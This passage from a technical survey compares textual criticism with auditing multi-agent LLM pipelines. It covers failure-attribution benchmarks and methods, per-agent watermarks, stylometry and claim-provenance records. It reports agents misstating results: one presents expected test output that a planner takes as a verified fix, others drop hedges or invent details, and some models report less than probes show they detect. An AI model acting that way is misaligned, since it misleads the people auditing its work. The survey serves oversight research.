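Finally, the editors look for a small set of potential ancestors that together account for all of a text's readings. For example, X and E together contain all the readings in C. The editors combine these sets for all the texts into an overall stemma, and may revise doubtful decisions about individual places along the way.

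In the original example, however, X is lost. A and B can't take its place, because each has one reading that is earlier than C's and one that is later. The remaining candidates, S, D and E, all have "two of three sites". The method would therefore treat "all three sites" as a change made by C's agent, which had only inherited it. An editor interested in the earliest text may tolerate this error, but it would lead an auditor to blame the wrong agent.

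Edmondson (2018), in *An Analysis of the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method Using Phylogenetics*, reports that many scholars find the method hard to understand and are sceptical of its results. Edmondson compared it with tree and network programs from biology on the Gospel of John and concluded that the method gave valid results but needed improvement. Both approaches start from the same collation, though, so their agreement can't reveal mistakes in it.

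Two of Edmondson's criticisms would matter in an audit. The method ranks a text's relatives without requiring a minimum level of agreement, so the closest available relative may still be a distant one. Its diagrams also don't show how strongly the evidence favours one direction, so a text with 51 of 100 earlier readings gets the same arrow as one with 95. Some New Testament scholars have declared that the method solves the problem of contamination. Heikkilä is more cautious, citing later work in which the method sometimes failed, and recommends testing it on traditions with known histories.

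### Graphs with several parents

*Trees of Texts* proposes drawing a stemma as a *directed acyclic graph*. Arrows run from each source to its copies, a text can have several incoming arrows, and no path leads back to its starting point. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) gives a manuscript two parents if its copyist took part of the text from each. Showing a second parent in the stemma of the pilot reports takes only one more arrow.

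```
S → X → Y → A, B
    X → C
S → Z → D, E
        E → C
```

A program can then test the graph against the collation row by row. In this graph, each error arises only once. "All three sites" starts at X and reaches A, B and C, while the missing condition starts at Z and reaches D and E, and then C through E. On any tree with S at the top, one of these errors has to arise twice.

However, adding an arrow can never make the fit worse, and with enough arrows almost any collation would fit. An arrow from D to C would work as well as the one from E, since D and E have the same readings. The auditor therefore needs some reason beyond the readings to believe that an arrow exists.

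A record of which agents could read which texts can supply that reason. If the configuration gave C's agent access to E but not to D, there can be no arrow from D to C. Manuscript editors rarely have such evidence. They may know that two manuscripts were once in the same library, but not that one copyist had both at hand.

The record still doesn't show which input supplied a particular claim. C's agent may have received E and ignored it. The figure of 4.7% was in both X and E, so comparing the texts can't show which one C's agent relied on. Only readings that differ between the inputs help, such as "all three sites", which was in X but not in E.

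Attribution tools can suggest where a claim came from but can't prove it. *LMLineage* finds the passage in each input document that best matches an output sentence, then compares these passages to decide which document supports the sentence. The agent may still have written the sentence from another source or from memory. An omission is even harder to trace, because C has no sentence about the audit for the tool to attribute.

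Attribution gets harder when agents also wrote the inputs, because a tool then has to repeat it at each earlier step. *Tokengeist* (2026) tries to recover these paths of attribution through conversations with many turns. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) still describes it as an open problem to trace individual claims through long runs in which agents paraphrase, combine and store evidence.

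### When agreement is not confirmation

An agent that reads several reports may treat their agreement as evidence that they are right. If it read A and B, it would find two reports of a 47% saving, both derived from Y. Ma and colleagues call this *false corroboration from shared provenance*. In their example, the procurement, product and finance departments each file a favourable review based on the same dashboard, and the approval lists them as three independent confirmations. Ma and colleagues define the risk but don't test it.

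Metales and colleagues tested something close to it with their news reports. Here is how often four models accepted false claims about invented people.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
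| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models accepted far more claims when shown copies, and the note hardly changed this. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when copies came with the note, but it accepted 36% when the three reports were worded differently and the note identified them as rewrites of one story. The reworded case is closer to a pipeline, where agents nearly always reword what they pass on.

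These models are fairly old, but a newer one made a similar mistake. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which reported on the same clinical trial. For each of three treatments, it identified the paper from an independent trial in all ten attempts. But when it had to weigh the evidence in separate calls, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration five times out of five. In two later cases, telling it to group papers by trial reduced this error from four times out of five to none. These few cases suggest that an agent needs instructions on how to use provenance as well as the provenance itself.

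Agents in a discussion can reach a consensus that comes entirely from one shared source. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how one early message that is confident but wrong can lead to many votes that depend on it. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents could keep relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it was gone. It recommends that developers separate first-hand evidence from claims that agents have repeatedly relayed.

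That requires recognising which reports share a source. When Metales and colleagues had three models reword 200 articles, a detector based on text similarity linked none of the rewrites to their originals. A second test checked for names that an earlier report lacked. It separated the rewrites almost perfectly from independent reports of the same event, but caught only 17% of real articles derived from a common source. Shared rare errors, such as the 47% figure, could help because they can survive rewording.

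Counting each source once is not always right either. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for how many independent reports k related ones are worth, if their errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three exact copies (ρ = 1) count as one report. At ρ = 0.5, three reports count as 1.5, because each still adds a little information. Shao and colleagues then gave models sets of six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them to count each source once. When errors in reports from the same source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in that case, but more accurate when the later reports were copies.

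The strength of the agreement as evidence also depends on the question. If three agents read the pilot document separately and all report 4.7%, the document very probably contains that figure, which is what an auditor looking for a distortion needs to know. Their agreement is not further evidence that the pilot will save 4.7%, because all three relied on the same document.

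## Finding the faulty step when the full log survives

With a complete log, the auditor has the whole graph and doesn't need to infer a stemma. The auditor still has to compare each agent's output with its inputs and judge which change made the run fail.

Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step *failure attribution*. They have mostly studied agents that answer difficult questions or fix software, where a run fails if the final answer is wrong. Distortion is only one possible cause of failure, since an agent may also search in the wrong place, repeat itself until time runs out or write faulty code.

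### Three meanings of "where it went wrong"

Suppose three agents handle the results of the pilot scheme. According to the source document, the scheme "may cut costs by 4.7%", and the run fails if the letter to the board presents the saving as certain. The drafting agent has instructions to avoid tentative language. The checking agent has the source document and must compare the letter with it. A program sends the letter once the checking agent approves it.

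| Step | Agent | Output | Result of correcting this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research agent | "The scheme will cut costs by 4.7%." | The drafting agent still writes "will", and the run fails. |
| 2 | Drafting agent | "We will save 4.7%." | The letter says "may", and the run succeeds. |
| 3 | Checking agent | "Approved." | The letter goes back for correction, and the run succeeds. |

The hedge first disappeared in the research agent's note. Restoring it there would not have helped, because the drafting agent would have removed it again. The earliest correction that would have saved the run was at step 2. The failure could still have been prevented until the checking agent approved the letter. An auditor could therefore blame any of the three agents, depending on what "where it went wrong" means.

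Finding the *first change* requires only the texts. If r₀ is what the source document has on some point and rₖ is what the text has after step k, the first change is at step

min{k : rₖ ≠ r₀}

The decisive error depends on what would have happened otherwise. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i and let the later agents continue from there. The decisive error is then at step

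min{i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0}

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

min{t : Z(τ′) = 1 for every possible run τ′ with the same first t steps}

Read literally, this would nearly always give the last step, since a language model could in principle write almost anything and a later agent might happen to produce the right answer. Chen and colleagues use a more practical rule, which counts the run as recoverable until a later agent whose job is to catch the mistake fails to do so. In the example, that makes the checking agent responsible.

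The definition of the decisive error has a similar problem with chance. A correction may save the run in seven reruns out of ten, and the definition doesn't set a cut-off for how many must succeed. It's also unclear how much an auditor may correct. Replacing an agent's whole output with the right answer would save many runs in which the agent had done nothing unusual.

### What the benchmarks measure

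Most work on failure attribution starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's two parts. In 126 short runs, averaging 8.7 steps, a system called CaptainAgent put together a team of agents for each task. The other 58 runs average 51.6 steps and come from hand-built systems such as Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. Experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. A method's *agent accuracy* is how often it picks the same agent as the experts, and its *step accuracy* is how often it picks exactly the same step.

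Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the runs, the logs didn't give a developer enough information to attribute the failure reliably. An agent that reports a wrong figure may have misread a correct document or faithfully copied a wrong one, and its output would look the same in both cases. A textual critic would call the first an innovation and the second an inherited error, and couldn't tell which had occurred without the exemplar, the text being copied.

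Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore records the full input to every step, along with the agents' instructions, the system's design and tool results. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, each with a working copy of the system so researchers can rerun it. Here is how often a model that could search the log found the right agent and step when parts of the record were missing.

| Evidence available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
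|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| No system design or settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full log raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 76% improvement. Inputs helped more than system information did, especially in finding the faulty step. Step accuracy with the full log fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the model was not told the correct answer to the task.

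Rerunning the system added little accuracy. One method chose suspect steps from the log, restarted the system from those steps and checked what a change would do. It identified the faulty step in 33.3% of cases, and its accuracy in identifying the faulty agent was less than a percentage point higher than without reruns. The reruns replayed only single steps, so longer ones might do better.

The experts didn't always agree on which agent or step was at fault. Before they discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So when a method picks a different step from the labelled one, its choice may sometimes be reasonable.

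Early errors were much harder to find in Magentic-One. Step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Most of that system's decisive steps came early. If a model identifies a late step in a long run as the faulty one, an auditor should check whether that step only made an earlier error visible.

Repeated halving works well for tracing one changed reading but badly for finding the faulty step in a log. In the benchmark's version, a model decides which half of the log contains the cause. This is much harder than checking whether a text contains a known error, and one wrong answer discards the half that contains the cause. On TraceElephant, this method found the right step in 12.9% of runs, compared with 28.1% when the model read the whole log at once.

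### Following an error through the log

EMFA, a method Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, separates steps that introduce an error from steps that pass it on. It has five stages, and a language model carries out most of the analysis.

1. The model works out from the task alone what a successful answer must contain. It then finds the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer.
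2. It divides the log into subtasks and links each step that produced some information to the later steps that used it.
3. Starting from the visible failure, the program follows these links backwards to collect the relevant steps. The model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on or transformed it, and where someone corrected it. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
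4. From the chain of errors and from the loops, the model selects at most two suspects each, preferring the earliest error that nobody corrected.
5. For each suspect, the model judges whether a minimal repair would have saved the run. If several repairs would have, it applies rules about responsibility, such as whether the fault lies with the agent that made a plan or the one that carried it out.

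The labels in the third stage closely match a textual critic's categories of innovation, inheritance and correction. But EMFA doesn't rely on the assumption that the agent that introduced an error also made the decisive one, which would be wrong in the pilot example.

With GPT-4o, EMFA found the faulty step in 50.0% of the short runs in Who&When and 32.8% of the long ones, without being given the correct answers. A simple prompt containing the whole log reached 15.9% and 5.2%. When Liao and colleagues removed EMFA's loop detection, step accuracy on the short runs fell to 33.3%. Loops therefore seem to matter a good deal, and comparing what texts claim could easily miss them, since an agent can repeat a fruitless search without changing any claim.

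EMFA's last stage doesn't rerun anything, so its prediction of what a repair would have done is one model's opinion, although the experts who labelled the benchmark also relied on judgment. The method also did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, with a step accuracy of about 40% for each on the short runs. This may mean that its prompts and rules suit GPT-4o unusually well.

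### Looking for causes in a graph

DCFA, from September 2026, is meant to link causes with effects, whereas EMFA's links show where information went. A model first lists every step that looks faulty, including minor faults that later agents could have repaired. It then adds an arrow from step p to step q only if p came first, q would not have happened without p, and p was enough to bring q about. The model judges the last two conditions by reasoning about what would happen if the steps were changed. It then uses the resulting graph to make an initial guess at the decisive error.

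To test the guess, the model writes a corrected version of the whole log. DCFA then combines corrected steps 1 to i with the original steps after i and has a model predict the final answer. The score S(i) is the cosine similarity between the embedding of that answer and the embedding of the correct one. The credit for correcting step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

The program starts from the first guess and moves along the arrows in both directions. Each time, it picks the neighbouring step with the most credit, and it stops when no neighbour has any. A model then makes the final choice from the steps the program visited.

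Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The agents had to name the character missing from a line of code. The right answer was a backtick, but they answered "k".

| Step | Agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | WebSurfer | Returned incomplete definitions of the language's symbols |
| 9 | Orchestrator | Treated the search as complete and moved on |
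| 12 | Assistant | Made up the missing details and suggested "k" |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first guess was step 9. The search through the graph then led to step 12, which the benchmark also labels as the decisive error. Wang and colleagues argue that another search could have filled the gap left at step 8, but that later agents could not easily detect the invented details.

Their argument is sensible, but the scoring favours late steps. The score for step 12 includes the effect of correcting all earlier steps. If a run needs corrections at steps 8 and 12, the predicted answer becomes right only once both are in place, so step 12 gets all the credit. DCFA also defines the decisive error more loosely than EMFA does. When no single correction would fix a run, DCFA chooses the error whose correction helps most.

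The scores may also be unreliable when answers differ in one small detail, which embeddings can miss. DCFA needs the correct answer, which someone auditing a real pipeline may not have.

DCFA's step accuracy, averaged over six models, was 44.8% on the short runs and 20.7% on the long ones. Most of this accuracy came from the graph and the first guess. The further search raised the overall average from about 30% to 33% and increased the time per run from 32 seconds to roughly 300.

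### How well current models do

Newer models now match these methods using only a simple prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested several of these models on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026).

| Approach | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| DCFA with GPT-5 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
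| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The percentages for the simple prompts are consistent with a test set of about 63 short and 28 long runs, so the comparison with the other rows is rough. The two Claude models differ by 3.6 points, which is equivalent to one long run. Agent accuracy was higher, and Opus 5 picked the right agent in 66.7% of the short runs and 82.1% of the long ones.

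Training on labelled failures can help a great deal. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a dedicated model to combine each step with the steps around it and the record of the agent that performed it. On a different collection of runs, the model found the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%, compared with 54.3% and 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An operator whose pipeline fails often might be able to collect enough labelled examples to train a similar model.

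Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models miss the faulty step because they can't detect it or because their answers leave it out. As seven small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) processed each log, they recorded the models' internal activity at the end of every step. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to pick out the faulty step from that activity.

The probe found the faulty step more often than any of three prompting methods in all 14 combinations of model and run type. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was right in 47.6% of the short runs and the best prompt in 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

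The name is slightly too strong, because the probe learned from labelled examples that the prompted model didn't have, and it might have picked up general patterns in which steps tend to be faulty. A further experiment gives better evidence. A language model's *attention heads* bring information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. The team found some heads that concentrated on the faulty step and others that strongly influenced the answer. They took a vote among the first group and added the result to the signal from the second. This *grafting* raised the Qwen model's score to 30.2% and beat every prompt in all 14 combinations. The models therefore had some usable information about the faulty step that their answers didn't reflect.

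The probes and grafts need access to a model's internals, and Zheng and colleagues didn't apply them to the large commercial models, so auditors who use those models can't assume that a similar gap exists. It still seems worth asking a model for its evidence at several steps instead of accepting a single step number.

### An auditor that has to quote its evidence

Ma and colleagues built an agent that audits the simulated workplaces in *EAIR* and must give its evidence. It receives the messages, tool results and final documents from a run, along with the company's policies and each agent's permissions. It also gets documents that no agent opened, so it can tell whether evidence was missing or ignored. It doesn't see the program behind the simulation or what kind of failure the experiment was designed to produce.

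For each failure, the auditor fills in a structured report and must name the handoff where an organisational rule broke down, the first step where something looked wrong, the path from there, and the resulting harm. Each piece of evidence includes a quotation of at most 300 characters, and a program checks that the quotation occurs in the cited step. If the auditor can't establish any harm, the finding remains a lead.

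The path to the false approval of the 18% discount runs through five handoffs. The auditor's report links three changes, with quotations for each: the manager's doubt is missing from the first summary, the review is wrongly recorded in the database, and the final email announces the approval. Checking the email alone would catch the false claim but not show how it arose. The quotations prove that the changes happened, but not that the first two caused the last, especially as the documents in between stated the requirement correctly. Testing that would require restoring the manager's doubt in the first summary and rerunning everything after it.

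Ma and colleagues also have a rule for deciding whether a handoff contributed to a failure or only passed on an earlier error. If one agent invents a figure and the next repeats it word for word, with its source and hedges intact, the handoff hasn't contributed. It has contributed if the second agent records the figure as verified, drops the source or approves something because of the figure. An agent that passes on an error unchanged is also responsible if its job was to check. A textual critic would recognise most of this rule, but not the last part, because a copyist who reproduces an error has done the job faithfully.

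Of 100 test runs, 44 contained the failure the simulation was designed to produce. The auditor, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a problem in all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56, and some of these were real failures of another kind. Evidence for 80 of its 81 findings could be traced to the log, compared with 42 of 87 findings when the same model wrote a free-form report.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the report's format, not the model, makes findings checkable, but their figures show that the model matters too. With the same format, Grok 4.20 reported a problem in only 18 of the 44 runs, and the evidence held up for 21 of its 28 findings. A quotation can pass the program's check without supporting the claim attached to it, so the team assesses support separately.

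The auditor also found problems in logs from systems that the team hadn't built. In one, an agent gave the output it expected from a test and said it had not yet run the test. The planning agent mistook the expected output for a real result and declared the software fix verified. A collation would show the change from "expected" in one text to "observed" in the next.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the workflow

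The auditor's report ends with a plan for preventing the failure. A second agent changes the workflow to follow that plan. It can add a check or alter an agent's instructions, but it can't replace the models or change the task or the scoring. A third agent reviews the changes, and then the team runs the repaired workflow 20 times on new cases.

This worked well in a simulation where an assistant asks a specialist for information on an employee's behalf. Before the repair, restricted details reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The auditor traced one of these failures to a request that didn't specify what the employee was allowed to see. The repair required every request to include that information, and no restricted details reached the employee in 20 runs afterward.

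The result for the discount workflow is less convincing. After the repair, which strengthened the last check before the email, 3 of the 20 emails still misstated whether the discount had been approved. That is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 36%, which easily includes the original rate of 25.3% across ten models. The retest also used only GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't among those ten, so any improvement could be due to chance or to the change of model.

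In the remaining failures, an old summary overrode a later approval, or an earlier document had already recorded an undecided request as approved. Textual critics would call this contamination between versions of different ages. Ma and colleagues recommend keeping one authoritative record of the decision, with version numbers, and checking every document against it.

Even a completely successful repair shows that a control is useful, not where the error entered. For example, a strict check on the last email could stop a false approval no matter which agent invented it. Testing the diagnosis requires changing only the suspect text and leaving the rest of the workflow alone.

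### What a collation adds to a full log

Comparing readings one by one, as textual critics do, is still useful when every text survives. For each step, an auditor can code the claims in the agent's inputs and output. A reading in the output that differs from the source document is inherited if it appears in any of the inputs. Otherwise, the agent introduced it. Here is the result for the certainty of the saving in the letter to the board.

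| Agent | Received | Wrote | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | "may" | "will" | Innovation |
| Drafting agent | "will" | "will" | Inherited |
| Checking agent | "may" in the source, "will" in the letter | Approval | Inherited error that it should have caught |

This locates the first change at a single hop, and anyone can verify it by reading two short quotations. A team that disputes the finding can point to the row it thinks is wrong. A model that names step 2 as the decisive error is instead predicting how a run that never happened would have gone, and on the benchmarks such predictions are wrong about half the time or more.

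The table can also mislead by making the drafting agent look blameless, because that agent only repeated what it had received. The surviving texts don't show whether it would have removed the hedge anyway. To find out, the auditor has to restore "may" in the research note and run the drafting step again, perhaps 20 times. If "will" comes back in 18 of those runs, correcting the research agent alone would rarely have kept the error out of the letter. The same rerun measures how easily two agents make the same error, and it lets the auditor estimate which error was decisive.

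A claim table doesn't reveal failures that leave the claims unchanged, such as a loop or a search that the agents should have run but didn't. It also requires a log that includes each agent's inputs. If a tool cut off a note and the agent saw only the first half, an auditor who has the full note will wrongly attribute the omission to the agent.

TraceElephant would be a good way to test how much the table of claims helps, because its logs include the inputs and its systems can be rerun. Researchers could give the same model each failed run with and without the table and compare how often it finds the faulty step. They would need to report results for distortions separately from those for loops and faulty code, since the table might help only with distortions.

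## Marking text and claims so their origin can be recovered

An auditor who has no log and no second version of the letter to the board can compare it only with the source document. The letter can still contain evidence of who wrote it if the agents marked their words as they wrote. But these marks identify writers, and an auditor usually wants to know where a claim changed, so some researchers attach a record to each claim instead.

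### A secret key for each agent

In Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), a method from Nian and colleagues, each agent leaves a hidden statistical signature in its wording, a kind of *watermark*. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and IET adjusts these scores slightly.

1. The agent's secret key and the preceding text determine a shuffle of the vocabulary, so the order keeps changing.
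2. The program raises the scores at some places in the shuffled order and lowers them at others, in a fixed pattern that also depends on the key.
3. It puts the vocabulary back in order, and the model picks the next token as usual.

When "cut" and "reduce" would fit about equally well, the key may tip the choice. A reader notices nothing, because the favoured words differ from place to place. An auditor who has the key can repeat each shuffle and look up how strongly the key favoured the token that actually appears. If yⱼ is the token at position j, πₐ,ⱼ is agent a's shuffle at that position and kₐ is its fixed pattern, the token's score for agent a is

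xⱼ(a) = kₐ[πₐ,ⱼ(yⱼ)]

A single token reveals almost nothing, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

This average tends to be positive for the agent that wrote the window and close to zero for the others. Nian and colleagues use windows of 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, and move them 16 tokens at a time. Here are invented scores for a text in which a research agent wrote the first 80 tokens and a drafting agent wrote the rest.

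| Tokens in window | Research agent | Drafting agent | Checking agent | Lead of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| 49–112 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 97–160 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.29 |

The lead collapses where a window covers the words of two agents. To find such a *change point*, the program keeps a running total of how far the lead departs from its average:

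Cₜ = Σ (zᵢ − z̄)

Here zᵢ is the lead at position i, z̄ is the average lead in the segment, and the sum runs from the start of the segment to t. The program puts a boundary where Cₜ is furthest from zero, if that distance passes a threshold, and then repeats the search. It attributes each segment to the agent whose key fits it best.

### How well the marks work

Nian and colleagues first tested IET on teams of four, five or six agents, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 cases for each combination. Every agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B. IET assigned 82 to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which judged from the text alone, assigned less than 33% correctly. Two older watermarks reached 74 to 84% when each agent had its own key, so separate keys account for much of IET's accuracy. Adding the keys of eight agents that took no part hardly changed the result.

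The second test used failed runs from Who&When, the benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. The team either replaced all the agents' names with "Agent" or joined the text together and cut it again at random points. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B to name the responsible agent, with and without IET's reconstruction of which agent wrote which text.

| How the model read the log | Intact log, no marks | Names removed, no marks | Names removed, IET | Boundaries corrupted, no marks | Boundaries corrupted, IET |
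|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 36.7% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| By repeated halving | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 31.7% | 35.3% |

The improvement with names removed partly results from the test's design, since a model can hardly name the right agent when every agent is called "Agent". Accuracy in finding the faulty step, which doesn't require a name, rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points. When the model read the log step by step, it did slightly better with corrupted boundaries and IET than with the intact log, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

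IET also needs every agent to cooperate. Each has to apply its key while writing, and a trusted auditor has to hold a registry of all the keys. Applying a key requires control over the model's token scores, which customers of a commercial model often don't have. The scoring rule always picks a registered agent, so it would attribute a paragraph written by a person or an unregistered agent to whichever registered agent's key fit best. Nian and colleagues don't consider agents that deliberately remove or forge marks.

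### When a last agent rewrites everything

In the first test, each agent's words survived unchanged, but a drafting agent usually writes a new text. Suppose the agents behind the letter to the board had all used IET. The research agent changed "may" to "will", and the drafting agent then wrote "We will save 4.7%" in its own words. The whole sentence would have the drafting agent's mark, although the research agent had already removed the hedge. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how a model can add its own watermark while rephrasing somebody else's text, so a mark doesn't show that the writer originated the claim.

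The opposite mistake can happen when a later agent changes only "4.7%" to "47%" in another agent's paragraph, because the mark in the surrounding words will point to the paragraph's original writer. Shortening the window to 16 tokens lowered IET's accuracy in a four-agent chain from about 86% to 81%, and even that window is much longer than one number. When an agent leaves something out, there are no words to carry a mark.

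Nian and colleagues tested only fairly mild rewriting, and they gave the program the true boundaries between agents. Token accuracy fell by 2.4% when the text was translated into French and back, by 5.3% when it was translated into Chinese and back, and by 5.6% when a tenth of the segments were replaced with unmarked text. The translations kept much of the original wording, so they were an easier test than a full rewrite by another agent. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting progressively erodes the mark.

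Other watermarks have done badly when a model paraphrased the text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), paraphrasing by a model from another family cut detection to 34.9% for one marked model and 57.0% for another. *AliMark* (2026) tested KGW, one of the two older watermarks in Nian and colleagues' comparison. KGW always ranked marked texts above unmarked ones before paraphrasing, but only 56 to 63% of the time afterwards, when guessing would give 50%.

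*WeaveMark* (2026) hides a 16-bit message in a text. It recovered the message from over 98% of truncated texts but only 36.6% of texts translated into another language and back. The best rival method recovered it from 4.0% of the translated texts. Choosing among four agents is easier than recovering a whole message, so IET might hold up better. Still, a complete rewrite will probably remove most of the earlier marks.

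IET is therefore better suited to reports that a program assembles from different agents' sections. It could also help when several versions survive without a log, because the marks would show which agent wrote each version and collating the versions would show where the claim changed.

### Recognising a model by its style

Scholars can often recognise a scribe by the handwriting, even if the scribe copied every word faithfully. Language models have habits of wording that might identify them in a similar way. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested whether those habits reveal which model wrote a text when all the models have the same narrow job. The texts came from a system that analyses political statements, such as a claim that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty. Its designer had proposed hiding the models' names because models may favour one another.

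Dietrich trained a small classifier to recognise text from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral, with a fifth category for unknown models. It scored 0.991 out of 1 in cross-validation on statements left out of training, and 0.978 on 24 further statements. The score combines how many of a model's texts the classifier finds with how often its attributions to that model are right. About 440 training texts were enough for a score of 0.977. GPT-5.2, for example, was recognisable partly because it often used the phrase "not verifiable as stated". An operator could train a similar classifier on samples from its own pipeline, but Dietrich used only first-hand analyses that no later agent had rewritten.

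The newest models can sometimes identify a text's source without training examples or a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. It named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from eight other companies. It named the exact model 10.7% of the time. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, which fits reports that both models were trained by their companies on Claude's outputs. A text in one model's style may therefore come from another model trained on the first model's outputs.

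Style can survive some rewriting. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell apart answers from five chat models. A classifier trained on another model's paraphrases of those answers still identified the original model 91.4% of the time. When the answers were summarised instead, accuracy fell to 58.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. But those models chose the content of their answers, and an agent relaying a memo has much less choice. Rewriting also adds the rewriter's own habits, as *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found with earlier models.

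An agent that only edits a text may be harder to detect than one that writes it. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared people's writing with texts that models had written or edited. Measures of style separated the models' own writing from people's quite well, but were much worse at detecting when a model had edited a person's text.

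The comparison with handwriting fails when two agents run on the same model. Two scribes from the same school still have different hands, but two such agents, given the same input and settings, have the same probability of writing any particular sentence. Even changing the settings makes little difference. When Sun, Yin and colleagues varied how one Llama model picked its next word, their classifier told the versions apart with only 50 to 59.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

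Giving agents different instructions can help an auditor tell them apart, even when they run on the same model. *Back in Style* (2026) found that characters played by the same model were close to indistinguishable when their prompts gave only a general type, but moderately distinguishable when the prompts gave detailed instructions about style. However, the auditor would then be recognising the instructions, which another agent might share.

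Differences in subject matter may also help. In Nian and colleagues' tests, a method that used no marks compared passages with typical text from each agent and assigned 73 to 77% of the tokens to the correct agent, even though every agent ran on the same model. IET doesn't depend on these differences, because it gives each agent its own key.

### Sending each claim with its record

Marks and style identify who wrote a passage, but not whether that writer introduced a claim or inherited it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou attach each claim's history to the claim itself. Each agent receives a claim with its support status, source, evidence and a list of earlier transfers, and must pass the same fields to the next agent.

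Cao and Dou used claims from a fact-checking dataset that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Five agents in turn wrote a "concise verified summary" of each claim, with no new evidence to verify it against. Some chains were run by a single small model, and in others five different models took one step each. Here are the results after the fifth step.

| | One model, text only | One model, with records | Five models, text only | Five models, with records |
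|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original claim | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Contradicts the original claim | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Share of content that is unsupported | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

The improvement is very large, possibly because a labelled field for the claim turned a summarising task into a copying task. With records, the first three agents in the five-model chain produced texts that were indistinguishable from the original on the semantic measure, which suggests that they mostly copied the claim. Cao and Dou haven't yet tested which parts of the record matter, and a pipeline that has to write a readable report can't copy everything.

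### Merged claims and altered records

The test passed single claims along a straight chain, and Cao and Dou leave branching for later work. Merging is harder. Suppose an agent receives these two claims:

- "The pilot may cut costs by 4.7%", from the pilot report, status unconfirmed.
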